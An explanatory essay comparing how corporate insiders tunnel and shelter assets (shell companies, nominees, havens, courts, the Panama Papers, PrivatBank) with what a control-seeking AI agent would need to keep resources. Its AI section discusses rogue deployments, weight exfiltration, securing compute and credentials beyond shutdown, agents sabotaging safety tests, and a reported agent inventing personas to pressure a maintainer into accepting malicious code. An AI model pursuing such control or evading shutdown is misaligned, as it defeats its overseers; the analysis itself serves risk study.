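# What Expropriators and Control-Seeking AI Agents Need in Order to Keep What They Take

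## Taking, keeping and staying in operation

Expropriation occurs when a company's insiders, meaning its managers or controlling shareholders, take its value at the expense of its other owners, its lenders or, in the case of a bank, its depositors. It ranges from theft to deals that look like ordinary business. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000), in *Investor protection and corporate governance*, list forms such as excessive executive pay, jobs for unqualified relatives, and the sale of company assets below market price to another firm that the insiders own. Economists use the term tunneling when insiders move assets or profits out of a company to themselves, often through such sales. The term comes from the Czech Republic of the 1990s, where it evoked removing assets through an underground tunnel. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000) brought it into economics in *Tunnelling*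 and pointed out that much tunneling is legal.

AI safety researchers worry that a control-seeking AI agent could become a new kind of insider. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, accounts and services. A control-seeking agent would act to gain or keep power over resources, or over its own operation, against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that an agent with goals its developer did not intend could become a privileged insider at an AI company. Economists and lawyers have studied human insiders for decades, and their findings are a reasonable starting point for asking what such an agent would need to keep anything it took.

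### A cheap warehouse

Suppose one person holds 30% of a furniture company's shares and controls its board, while small investors hold the other 70%. The company has a warehouse worth €10 million. The controlling shareholder gets the board to sell it for €4 million to a property firm that the shareholder wholly owns. The property firm gains €6 million, and the furniture company loses the same amount. The shareholder bears 30% of that loss, or €1.8 million, and so gains €4.2 million overall, which is the amount the small investors lose.

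The property firm might then lease the warehouse back to the furniture company at an inflated rent. Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2014), in *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling*, compare a company to a grove of apple trees, where the cheap sale amounts to stealing trees and the inflated rent to stealing part of each year's crop. The sale captures all the future income from the warehouse in one transaction, while the rent brings in money only as long as the owner can make the furniture company keep paying it.

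Either way, the small investors may still sue to reverse the sale. A lender who counted on the warehouse as security may join them, and if the furniture company fails, a liquidator will review its old contracts. A prosecutor may also investigate. If the owner sells the warehouse on for cash, the owner has to keep the money where claimants cannot easily find or seize it, but still be able to spend it. All this depends on other people: the clerk who registers the title, the bank that holds the money, the judge who hears the suit, and perhaps a minister who can influence the prosecutor.

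### What theft costs

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, put the owner's decision into a short model. The owner holds a share α of the company and diverts a fraction s of its profit before paying out the rest as dividends. Diversion is wasteful, because the owner must set up intermediary companies, take legal risks and so on. The waste, as a fraction of profit, is c(k, s), where k measures how well the law protects outside shareholders. The owner alone bears it. For each euro of profit, the owner ends up with

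α(1 − s) + s − c(k, s),

which is the owner's share of the dividends, plus the diverted profit, minus the waste.

The model assumes that each further slice of profit costs more to divert than the one before, and that better legal protection steepens the rise. A diverted euro gives the owner a whole euro but takes away α euros of dividends, for a gain of 1 − α. The owner therefore keeps diverting until the cost of taking one more euro reaches 1 − α. As a special case La Porta and colleagues use the quadratic cost c = ks²/2. The cost of a little more diversion is then ks, and setting ks equal to 1 − α gives the owner's best choice:

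s = (1 − α)/k,

or 1 wherever the formula gives more than 1, since nobody can divert more than the whole profit.

For the furniture company's owner, α is 0.3. When shareholders are well protected (k = 7), the owner diverts 10% of the profit and the outside shareholders lose 7% of it. When k = 2, the owner diverts 35% and they lose 24.5%. Half of their loss reaches the owner as net gain, and the other half covers the cost of diversion. Once k falls to 0.7, the owner takes all the profit. An owner with a larger stake diverts less, because more of the damage falls on the owner's own dividends. With k = 2, an owner holding 60% would divert 20%.

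La Porta and colleagues tested the model on share prices, since investors should pay less for a company whose controller is likely to rob them. They studied 539 large firms with a controlling shareholder in 27 wealthy economies, using Tobin's q, the ratio of the market value of a firm's assets to the cost of replacing them. The median was 1.37 in countries with English-derived common law, which tends to protect small shareholders better, and 1.20 in civil law countries. After allowing for sales growth and the controller's stake, they estimated the difference at about 0.28. This is limited support for the model. The regression accounts for under a tenth of the variation between firms, and the model's prediction that an owner's stake matters less where the law is strong was not borne out by a statistically significant effect. The evidence is also indirect, as La Porta and colleagues acknowledge,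 because they observed prices and not diversion itself.

In the 2002 paper, k describes only shareholder protection. The costs behind it are those of disguising and defending a taking, which insiders can also reduce in other ways. A haven is a jurisdiction whose secrecy, law or refusal to cooperate shelters assets or people from claims made elsewhere, which makes the proceeds cheaper to hide. A compliant court approves a taking or refuses to undo it, either because the law allows it or because somebody has influenced the judges, and this reduces the risk of having to return the money. Political protection is help from officials that keeps an insider from investigation, charge, extradition or loss of assets, and it reduces the risk of prison. If k is broadened to cover these influences, each of them lowers k, and a lower k means a larger s.

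That reading of the model applies only to help that makes each additional euro cheaper to take. A flat yearly fee for a shell company, which has no real business and exists to hold assets or pass on payments, does not change the best s, only whether diversion is worth starting. At k = 7 the owner nets 3.5% of the profit, so fixed costs above that would end the scheme. In the model, the owner also diverts, pays the cost and is finished, but in reality a claimant may turn up ten years later, after the friendly minister has left office. An insider who takes a lot because k is low today is therefore betting that it will stay low.

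### Three situations of an AI agent

How much an AI agent must obtain for itself depends on where it runs and who knows about it.

An authorised agent runs part of a firm with the firm's consent, which is already common at AI companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. An authorised agent has to obtain almost nothing for itself. The firm pays for its compute (the chips, memory and electricity on which an AI model runs) and issues its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that systems accept as proof of permission to act), and it can withdraw both. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu,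 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent sponsor-bound and notes that its sponsor can halt it by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. A control-seeking agent in this position would mainly need the firm's continued trust. It could do harm through the work the firm had given it, for instance by sabotaging safety tests or tampering with the training of the next model.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an earlier post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, used the term for any case where a model is run without its safety measures, whether by employees, thieves or the model itself. The post separated deployments inside the AI company's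 datacenter from those on hardware outside the company's control.

A rogue deployment on the company's own machines uses the company's chips and electricity without paying for them. But nobody has assigned it any compute, so it must divert some from approved work. It also needs access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it must avoid detection. Redwood Research thought that an agent doing AI development with direct access to the weights could start one easily, perhaps with only about twenty lines of code, and that ten chips for one hour would allow thousands of unsupervised steps, which the agent could use to look for a more lasting arrangement. Such a deployment is vulnerable because the company knows where its datacenter is and can shut it all down, though at great expense. METR judged that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly start small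 rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

An agent running on outside machines escapes that switch but must supply for itself everything the firm used to provide. Its weights have to be copied out of the datacenter, and it has to rent or break into someone else's hardware to run them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an escaped AI, lists labour, finance and energy alongside compute among the resources such an agent would accumulate. Qu and colleagues write the financial requirement as an inequality. Over any given period, an agent that pays its own way must expect to earn at least its total spending on model use, software tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Stealing computing time would relax the inequality but give the victim a reason to look for the thief. If the agent can sustain itself, there may be no single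 organisation able to end the deployment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once self-copying agents have spread across many networks, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

AI developers also distinguish between the two kinds of rogue deployment. Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview has one chapter on a persistent rogue deployment inside the company and another on a model that copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. Mixed cases are also possible. *Signals in the Noise* mentions an authorised system that begins to acquire outside resources without permission.

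### A claim and a running process

After the sale, the warehouse owner holds a set of claims. These have value because other people honour them. The registry lists the property firm as owner, the bank pays out the balance on request, and the court turns the small investors away. The claims need little upkeep from hour to hour, so the owner can fall ill, or even go to prison, and still own the warehouse. An AI agent, by contrast, is a running process that can act only while chips are executing the model. Somebody, willingly or not, must keep supplying the chips, power, network connection and working credentials.

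Cryptocurrency is a good test of the distinction because an agent can hold it. Whoever has the cryptographic keys controls the money without a bank, and some promoters of wallets for agents say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects this inference because operators can still shut down the models or infrastructure that the agent relies on. Qu and colleagues similarly point out that if an agent earns enough to cover its costs but runs on one rented server, shutting down that server disables the agent, however much money it has.

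The distinction is not always clear. The inflated rent on the warehouse is more like a process, because it stops when the owner loses control of the furniture company. Model weights are a file that can sit on a disk for a year and then be run again, but the file does nothing in the meantime, and somebody or something has to start it.

Expropriators and AI agents differ most when a third party refuses to cooperate. An owner whose bank freezes an account can hire a lawyer and fight for years, but an agent whose host stops its process can do nothing more unless another copy is running elsewhere. If this contrast holds up, an agent needs compute and credentials first, and a haven, court or patron would matter to it only insofar as they kept those available. Havens, courts and patrons matter most to an expropriator because they determine whether its claims survive.

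### A hypothesis about motive

The model of theft rests on the assumption that the owner wants money. The corresponding assumption about an AI agent, that it seeks control, is a hypothesis with only limited support from the incidents so far.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its assigned exercise. The testers had left internet access open and turned off the misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means.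 Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about security incidents involving its own models. It called their actions misaligned but found that the models were always trying to solve the assigned exercises, except in some cases where they tried to break off the task. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

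There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this record. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. They also report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned, so finding no misalignment with such evaluations is weak evidence that there is none. METR thought it plausible that agents inside AI companies had a motive for small rogue deployments, but by motive it meant only that they might attempt harmful actions, which they could do out of excessive zeal for an assigned task.

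Much of the analysis of needs doesn't depend on knowing the agent's motive. An agent that takes over a server to finish an exercise needs the same server, and the same working password, as one that is trying to escape its developer. But an agent that only wants to finish a task needs compute until the task is done, while one seeking lasting control would need the supply to continue after people had noticed and begun trying to cut it off.

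## Offshore accounts and shell companies

If the furniture company's controlling shareholder resells the warehouse and keeps the cash in a local bank in their own name, a claimant's lawyers can find the money fairly easily and a local judge can freeze it. An offshore structure makes both steps harder by separating the money from the owner's name and placing it under another country's law, but the owner can still spend it.

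### Companies, nominees and bank accounts

The usual way to hide who owns money is to hold it through a shell company. Such a company is a legal person, so it can own a house, sign a contract and hold a bank account. Businesses called corporate service providers form shell companies and sell them. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that one costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to obtain.

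A company register may still require the names of directors and shareholders, but the owner can list nominees instead. A nominee director signs the company's papers but has agreed in advance to follow another person's instructions. A nominee shareholder holds the shares on similar terms. *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2016) explains that if a client uses both kinds of nominee and has a private bank handle all dealings with the service provider, even the provider may not know the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the company.

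Owners can also hold one company through another, so that the register in one country lists the owner as a company in a second country, and the register there lists a company in a third. An investigator has to get information in each country, often from a government with little to gain by helping. A domestic court's judgment does not bind a foreign bank, so a claimant who finds the money must usually persuade a second court to act.

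A shell company can't receive or send payments until a bank opens an account for it, though crypto wallets are a partial exception. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects banks to establish who their customers are before and while serving them (know-your-customer checks). For a company account, this includes finding out who owns the company. The expropriator therefore needs a bank that either fails to discover who is behind the company or knows and keeps quiet.

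The money must also come back in a form the owner can use. A shell company might buy a house for the owner to live in, or invest in the owner's next business. Each transaction creates a new link between the owner and the money that an investigator may find.

Large thefts often involve offshore entities and shell companies. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Enron's chief financial officer used a network of offshore entities to move $42 million out of the company, and Parmalat's founder took $620 million through similar entities. Sharman's *Global Shell Games* cites a 2011 review of 213 grand corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts. These cases all came to light, so they are a poor guide to how companies use offshore secrecy when they aren't caught.

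### The Panama Papers

In April 2016 news organisations began reporting on 11.5 million documents leaked from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm and corporate service provider. The files covered about 214,000 companies the firm had set up over 45 years, more than half of them in the British Virgin Islands. O'Donovan and colleagues used the leak to study whether listed companies' secret offshore vehicles were used to make money for shareholders or to take it from them.

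The researchers first had to find the listed companies in the leaked files. In a 2017 draft of the study, they started with 23,540 listed firms, 1.3 million subsidiaries and nearly 1.9 million directors. They used software to match these names with those in the leak, allowing for differences in spelling but requiring the same home country. A firm counted as an offshore user if one of its subsidiaries, its directors or its subsidiaries' directors appeared in the files. The final version identifies 338 such firms.

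The matching has errors in both directions. A director may have owned an offshore company for reasons unrelated to the firm. Other firms were clients but hid behind nominees, so they ended up in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect of the leak too small.

The next step was an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return one would have expected without it. O’Donovan and colleagues used a year of earlier prices to estimate how strongly each share usually moved with the market. They subtracted that part of the return and added up the remainder over five trading days around each of three dates: the first reports on 3 April, the announcement on 26 April that a searchable database would follow, and its release on 9 May. They then estimated

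CAR = a + b × E + controls,

where CAR is a firm's cumulative abnormal return (the remainder just described) and E is 1 if the firm appeared in the leak and 0 if it did not. The controls include country, industry and size. The coefficient b is then the difference in return between firms in the leak and similar firms outside it.

O'Donovan and colleagues estimate the difference at −0.9%. The firms in the leak lost $174 billion of market value, about $500 million each. The loss was concentrated in firms with intense offshore activity that investors had been unable to see.

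### Why exposure can help a looted firm

The direction of the price change is evidence of how the secret company was used. Shareholders profit from the secret if the firm uses the company to pay bribes or evade tax, so they should lose when it comes out. If a manager uses the company to rob them, they should gain from exposure, because it makes further theft harder.

La Porta and colleagues' model of theft gives a rough estimate of the gain. If exposure raised the furniture company owner's cost of diverting profit by as much as an increase in k from 2 to 7, the part of the profit left for dividends would grow from 65% to 90%, and shares priced on dividends alone would rise by about 38%. This assumes investors had already guessed how much the owner was taking. If they had not, the leak would also be bad news, and the price might fall.

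The average firm in the leak lost value, so O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that offshore secrecy had on balance made money for shareholders, mainly through bribery and tax savings. To check whether the average hid cases of theft, they compared the exposed firms with one another. In the 2017 draft, exposed firms with subsidiaries in the most corrupt countries lost a further 0.9%. Firms that paid unusually little tax also lost more, with each standard deviation increase in measured tax avoidance associated with an extra 0.7% loss. Fines for past offences could explain some of these losses, but probably not all, because exposed firms' sales in corrupt regions later fell by 5 to 6% relative to those of other firms.

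The evidence of expropriation comes from comparing firms by corporate governance, which the draft measured in several ways, including the share of stock held by foreign institutions and a governance score from Bloomberg. Poorly governed firms, where managers can steal more easily, did better after the leak than well-governed ones. The authors' later summary says that poorly governed firms benefited from the leak, but the regressions in the draft show a smaller loss relative to well-governed firms, which is not necessarily a gain. The draft acknowledges that the difference may instead reflect exposure to US regulators, since some of the better-governed firms had US listings or subsidiaries and so had more to fear from them. An earlier draft, from November 2016, described the economic importance of tunneling as relatively limited.

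*Corporate Tax Havens and Transparency* (Bennedsen and Zeume, 2018) offers clearer support. It followed 17,331 listed firms in 52 countries as their home governments signed agreements to exchange tax information with havens. The agreements raised the value of affected firms by 2.5%, and by more where governance was weak or the haven structure was complex. Such agreements mostly change what insiders can hide in future, while the leak also exposed past offences. That may be why average firm value rose after the agreements but fell after the leak.

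The leak also allows a rough estimate of how common secret vehicles are. Mossack Fonseca had between 5% and 10% of the world market for shell companies, and 1.44% of the listed firms used it. If every firm used only one provider, between 14% and 29% of listed firms would have such vehicles. The true figure would be lower if firms often used several.

### Asking for an untraceable company

Under FATF standards, governments must be able to find the real owner of any company, so a corporate service provider should ask its customers for identification. In a set of experiments called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether providers asked.

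In the first round, around 2011, the researchers sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions. They wrote as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what identity documents the provider needed, and the researchers varied the rest at random. Some customers came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand, while others had profiles suggesting corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money for skipping the paperwork.

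Providers counted as compliant if they asked for a certified copy of a photo document, partially compliant if they accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if they asked for no photo identification. About 61% of the emails went unanswered. Of the replies, 22% came from providers willing to form a company without any identification.

Findley and colleagues use the results to calculate how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to be offered an untraceable company. The number was more than 25 in offshore centres, about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes FATF's founders. US providers answered few of the emails, but over 40% of those that replied offered a company without requiring identification.

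This measure counts an unanswered email as compliance. The provider might have been cautious, but it might also have been busy or never work with foreigners, as many US providers probably don't. But the ranking of havens above rich countries does not depend on this measure alone. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) analysed 2,161 of the requests, sent to 1,639 firms in 176 countries, and also found that providers in havens complied significantly more often.

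Havens had been under pressure for years to tighten their rules. In a database of financial regulation in 61 jurisdictions, Findley and colleagues found that by 2010 many offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than most large economies. Providers behaved better where laws were stricter, although the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. Mentioning the international rules in an email also had more effect on providers in havens than on those elsewhere, where it made little difference. Allred and colleagues later surveyed providers and found that roughly 70% did not know of the rules, though awareness was greater in the havens.

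Most providers paid little attention to how suspicious the customer looked. But Sharman notes that providers were wary of signs of terrorist financing, and that US providers became more careful when an email falsely claimed that the US tax authority enforced the ownership rules.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that met full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two groups of providers differed because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed. The slightly worse results may therefore not reflect a real change, but a decade of new ownership rules had produced no visible improvement.

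An expropriator who only wants an anonymous company thus has little reason to set one up in an offshore haven. The haven has to offer something more, such as a bank that will not report the account.

### Banks that report to foreign tax offices

Until the 2010s, a tax authority usually had to request information about a resident's foreign account, and it needed a specific suspicion to do so. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD drew up in 2014, made the exchange automatic. Banks and other financial institutions identify accounts belonging to residents of other participating countries and report balances and income every year to their own tax authority, which passes the reports to the tax authorities of those countries. Most countries began in 2017 or 2018. The United States does not take part but has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which requires foreign institutions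 to report on American customers.

Researchers soon found that the new system had reduced bank deposits in havens. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2019), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, estimated a fall of 14%. An OECD paper, *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, put it at 22%, and Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), in *Hidden Treasures*, at 25%. The older system of exchange on request had done less. The OECD estimate for its early years was about 10%, and Beer and colleagues found no significant effect.

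A customer who empties an account has not necessarily declared the money. *Hide seek hide* (2024) found that investors moved assets to places that had stayed, or recently become, more secretive than others. Some bought property, which the standard does not cover. Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into UK real estate. It also reports that total offshore financial wealth has not fallen, although the part that tax authorities cannot see has.

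The best measurements of that hidden part come from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matched about 650,000 foreign account reports a year to tax returns and bank transfers. It estimates that, of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden, Danes brought about 40% home and began declaring another 20%. A further 10% remained undeclared, but the tax authority could now find it by auditing people whose returns did not match the bank reports. Together, these three effects reduce the tax lost offshore by about 70%. Most of the repatriated money belonged to the richest 0.1% of households.

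Boas and colleagues looked at taxpayers in Denmark who had transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts, and in close to 30% of these cases no bank report had arrived. That is a large gap by the standards of domestic reporting. Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, and countries with weaker ones may gain less from the same reports.

Shell companies weaken the system further. In the statistics that Parrinello reviews, tax authorities could match between 82% and 96% of accounts in an individual's own name to a taxpayer. For accounts held through companies that merely own investments, Denmark and Great Britain could match only 60% to their true owners. Companies and other legal entities held 3% of the reported accounts in a sample of 16 countries, but 48% of the money.

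*When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) examines leaked records on around 4,500 customers of a bank in the Isle of Man. The records show how company accounts can be left out of a bank's reports. For 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, someone other than the bank, such as an investment adviser or trust company, had the duty to report. Some of these intermediaries had only a few owners and could have been controlled by the customers themselves, who would then in effect be reporting on themselves.

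The bank appears to have reported half of the remaining 19%. Another 32% of that remainder escaped reporting through exemptions, such as the one for companies that count as active businesses. The other 18% looked reportable to Bomare and Collin, though they caution that the bank may have had information that the leak didn't include. The bank's own reports thus covered just under a tenth of all this wealth. Accounts in a customer's own name, by contrast, had a reporting rate close to 100%.

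Even a perfect version of this system would do little to help the furniture company's small investors, because the reports go to tax authorities, not to shareholders or liquidators. An expropriator who declares the account and pays tax on the interest satisfies the tax office and can keep the stolen money where it is. Automatic exchange mainly hurts expropriators who also want to evade tax, although the reports may give investigators a lead if the law lets the tax authority share them.

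### Ownership registers

Registers of beneficial owners could help claimants more directly, because they name the person behind a company whether or not that person owes tax. The US Congress created one through the Corporate Transparency Act, and companies had to begin filing in January 2024. In August 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, permanently exempted US companies and US persons and said it would delete the information US persons had already filed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still file, and that they must report only their non-US owners. The register therefore leaves out a company formed in Delaware even if all its owners live abroad.

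The UK kept its public register, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found one owner listed as "Mr XXXXXX" and another as Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced identity checks, which became compulsory for new directors in November 2025, with a transition period of about a year for existing directors and owners. These checks should remove invented people from the register, but not necessarily nominees, because they are real people with real passports.

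In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers. A 2024 directive requires member states to give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, and to write this into national law by July 2026. So a small investor may have to show why the information matters before seeing it.

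### The bank, the intermediary and the leak

The bank is the hardest party in an offshore structure to do without. Money-laundering rules also require it to collect information on owners, so it already has much of what an investigator would want. Bomare and Collin therefore propose that banks report every account they maintain, instead of leaving the task to smaller intermediaries. But a Danish official can't audit or fine a bank in Singapore, so enforcement depends largely on the haven's own government. Parrinello cites research finding that strict enforcement by havens increased the repatriation of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

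A refusal by one service provider does little by itself, since the customer can try others. Providers matter more for the records they keep. Mossack Fonseca's clients had tried to separate their names from their companies, but the firm held records linking many of them to those companies, and a single leak exposed those records. Investigations followed in many countries, and O'Donovan and colleagues mention at least one legal case against a director who had used the firm's companies to expropriate funds.

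Closing the offshore company early gave little protection. In the 2017 draft, 38% of the exposed firms had already deactivated their offshore vehicles, on average seven and a half years before the leak. There was no statistically significant difference between their share price reactions and those of firms whose vehicles were still in use.

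## Courts that permit or protect a taking

A claimant who has found the money still needs a court to order its return. If the court refuses because the law allows the taking, new legislation can fix that. Legislation does little when someone has influenced the judges, and claimants may then do better in another country's courts.

### The duties of care and loyalty

When small investors challenge a deal like the sale of the furniture company's warehouse, judges in most legal systems test it against two duties. The duty of care requires a director to act as a reasonable and prudent person would in the same position. Courts usually apply it leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they defer to a director who has no conflict of interest unless the claimant shows negligence or wilful misconduct. The duty of loyalty applies when the director does have a conflict, and forbids insiders from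 profiting at the expense of shareholders.

The outcome of a case can depend on which duty the court applies. Under the duty of care, the small investors may have to show that the warehouse sale had no legitimate business purpose. If a common-law court applies the duty of loyalty instead, the owner's conflict of interest is enough to require the owner to show that the sale was fair.

Johnson and colleagues describe a French case in which the Peronnet family controlled SARL Peronnet and another firm, SAICO, held a minority stake in it. The family set up a second company that it alone owned. This company bought land, borrowed money to build a warehouse, leased the building to SARL Peronnet and used the rent to repay the loan. The family thus ended up with a warehouse that SARL Peronnet had largely paid for. SAICO sued, arguing that the chance to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet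 and that the family had taken it.

The court ruled for the family. It found that the lease did not harm SARL Peronnet, whose sales had grown, and that SAICO had also benefited from the growth. The deal therefore had a legitimate business purpose and did not serve only the family, which was enough under French law. The court did not consider whether the rent was fair.

An American or British court would probably have started with the rent. Johnson and colleagues expect that it would have been very suspicious of the family unless an independent valuation or the approval of independent directors showed that the lease resembled a deal between strangers. Suppose the new warehouse raised SARL Peronnet's yearly profit by €100,000 even though the rent was €50,000 above the market rate. SAICO would lose its case in France because it was better off than it would have been without the warehouse. A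 common-law court could instead compare the lease with a fair one and hold the family liable for the €50,000 a year that the company overpaid.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the importance of predictability in civil-law systems. When a statute lists forbidden deals, insiders know in advance what they may do, but they can also design an unfair deal that complies with the wording. Common-law judges have more freedom to apply a general standard of fairness to deals that no legislator foresaw.

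Continental courts also give more weight to interests other than those of shareholders, including those of a whole corporate group. In a Belgian case, minority shareholders of Barro accused its French parent, Flambo, of withdrawing money from Barro's accounts, diverting a contract from it and forcing it to buy the parent's new shares. The court did not object in principle to a subsidiary supporting its parent, as long as the subsidiary was not in danger of bankruptcy. It barred further transfers without judicial review but ordered no compensation for the earlier ones.

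These cases show that courts in rich countries with working legal systems have approved tunneling, but not how often. Johnson and colleagues chose them because legal experts considered them typical of their countries. They also note that American law has its own gaps. For example, the business judgment rule protects most takeover defences, even though managers may use them to keep their jobs.

### One deal in 72 countries

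To compare legal systems more broadly, Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta and two colleagues asked lawyers around the world about the same hypothetical deal. A man who controls two companies, owning 60% of one and 90% of the other, gets the first to buy something from the second at an inflated price. Each euro of overpayment costs him 60 cents and brings him 90. He obeys every rule on disclosure and approval. The lawyers described the obstacles he would face under the rules in force in May 2003. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2006), lawyers in 102 countries gave complete answers, and the final sample covers the 72 countries whose lawyers confirmed the data.

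The resulting anti-self-dealing index measures obstacles before and after the deal. The first group covers who must approve the deal and what the controller and the company must disclose. The second covers how easily small shareholders can sue, what they must prove and what evidence they can obtain. Common-law countries score much higher on average. The United Kingdom ranked fifth and Italy forty-second. Countries with higher scores also had larger stock markets relative to their economies.

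Djankov and colleagues could not identify a single best rule, but for large deals their results favour full disclosure combined with approval by disinterested shareholders, meaning those with no stake in the other side of the deal. Disclosure helps shareholders judge the price, and a vote lets them approve an honest sale or block a bad one before the assets move, instead of having to sue afterwards. In the furniture company, the small investors would vote on the €4 million sale knowing that the warehouse was worth €10 million. They would presumably reject it, and no judge would have to work out a fair price years later.

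Fines and prison sentences for deals that had met the disclosure and approval rules showed no benefit for stock markets. NBER stresses that this finding does not apply to concealed deals, such as those at Enron.

The index is better evidence about legal rules than about theft. Djankov and colleagues measured the size of stock markets, not the amount of tunneling. A country with many small investors may also pass protective laws because those investors vote. And the index records what the law required on paper, so a country could score well even if its judges took instructions from a minister.

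### Governors and bankruptcy judges

Influence over judges is hard to detect, because a judge who follows a politician's wishes will still cite the law. *Are Russian commercial courts biased?* (Ariane Lambert-Mogiliansky, Konstantin Sonin and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2007) looks for such influence by studying how courts in different regions applied the same federal statute.

Russia's 1998 bankruptcy law let creditors start proceedings over quite small overdue debts. A court could then liquidate the company or order a reorganisation, in which an outside manager took control and payments on old debts stopped. Reorganisation could save a viable business, but it could also protect a large local employer from its creditors and the federal tax authorities, or give control of it to a manager the regional governor trusted.

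Lambert-Mogiliansky and two fellow economists compared the number and type of bankruptcy proceedings across regions, taking into account how insolvent local firms were and how good the regional courts were. Courts ordered reorganisation significantly more often in regions where the governor was popular or had hostile relations with the federal government. Reorganisations were also more common where court quality was poor. They concluded that politically strong governors had influenced the courts and undermined the law.

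This evidence is statistical and does not prove that any particular judge gave in to pressure. Popular governors might have governed regions where more firms were worth saving. But that would not easily explain the link with hostility towards Moscow. A governor's quarrel with the federal government affects how much the governor would want to keep a factory's money from federal tax collectors, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the factory can recover.

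### How PrivatBank lost $1.9 billion

A dispute over PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, shows what a claimant can do when it does not trust its home courts. Ihor Kolomoisky and Hennadiy Bogolyubov helped found the bank in 1992 and held between 80% and almost 100% of its shares from 2006 to 2016. Most of the money in a bank comes from depositors, so owners can gain by diverting it even when they hold stakes so large that La Porta and colleagues' model of theft would predict little diversion. By 2016 PrivatBank had more than 20 million customers, nearly half of Ukraine's population.

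*Privatbank v Kolomoisky* (Richards, Flaux and Newey, 2019), a preliminary ruling by the Court of Appeal in London, sets out the bank's allegations. Between April 2013 and August 2014, the bank lent money to 46 Ukrainian companies that the two men controlled. The borrowers had no commercial track record or substantial assets. They contracted to buy wholly unrealistic quantities of commodities and industrial equipment from about 35 foreign suppliers, and had to pay the full price before delivery. Most of the suppliers were offshore companies, and the bank said the same men controlled them. As security for the loans, the borrowers pledged their rights to receive the goods, but those rights were worthless if nobody intended to deliver anything.

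The money moved through PrivatBank's branch in Cyprus. At first the suppliers sent it back, as Ukraine's exchange controls required, and the borrowers used it for the next round of payments. But under contracts dated between May and August 2014, about $1.9 billion did not return to the borrowers. Three English companies received about $1.8 billion of it, and three companies in the British Virgin Islands received the rest. All six immediately transferred the money to other accounts at the branch.

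Newer loans had been repaying older ones, which hid the losses from auditors and regulators. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Kolomoisky (Appellant) v JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank and another (Respondents)* (2026), the bank alleged that the money ultimately funded the owners' other businesses.

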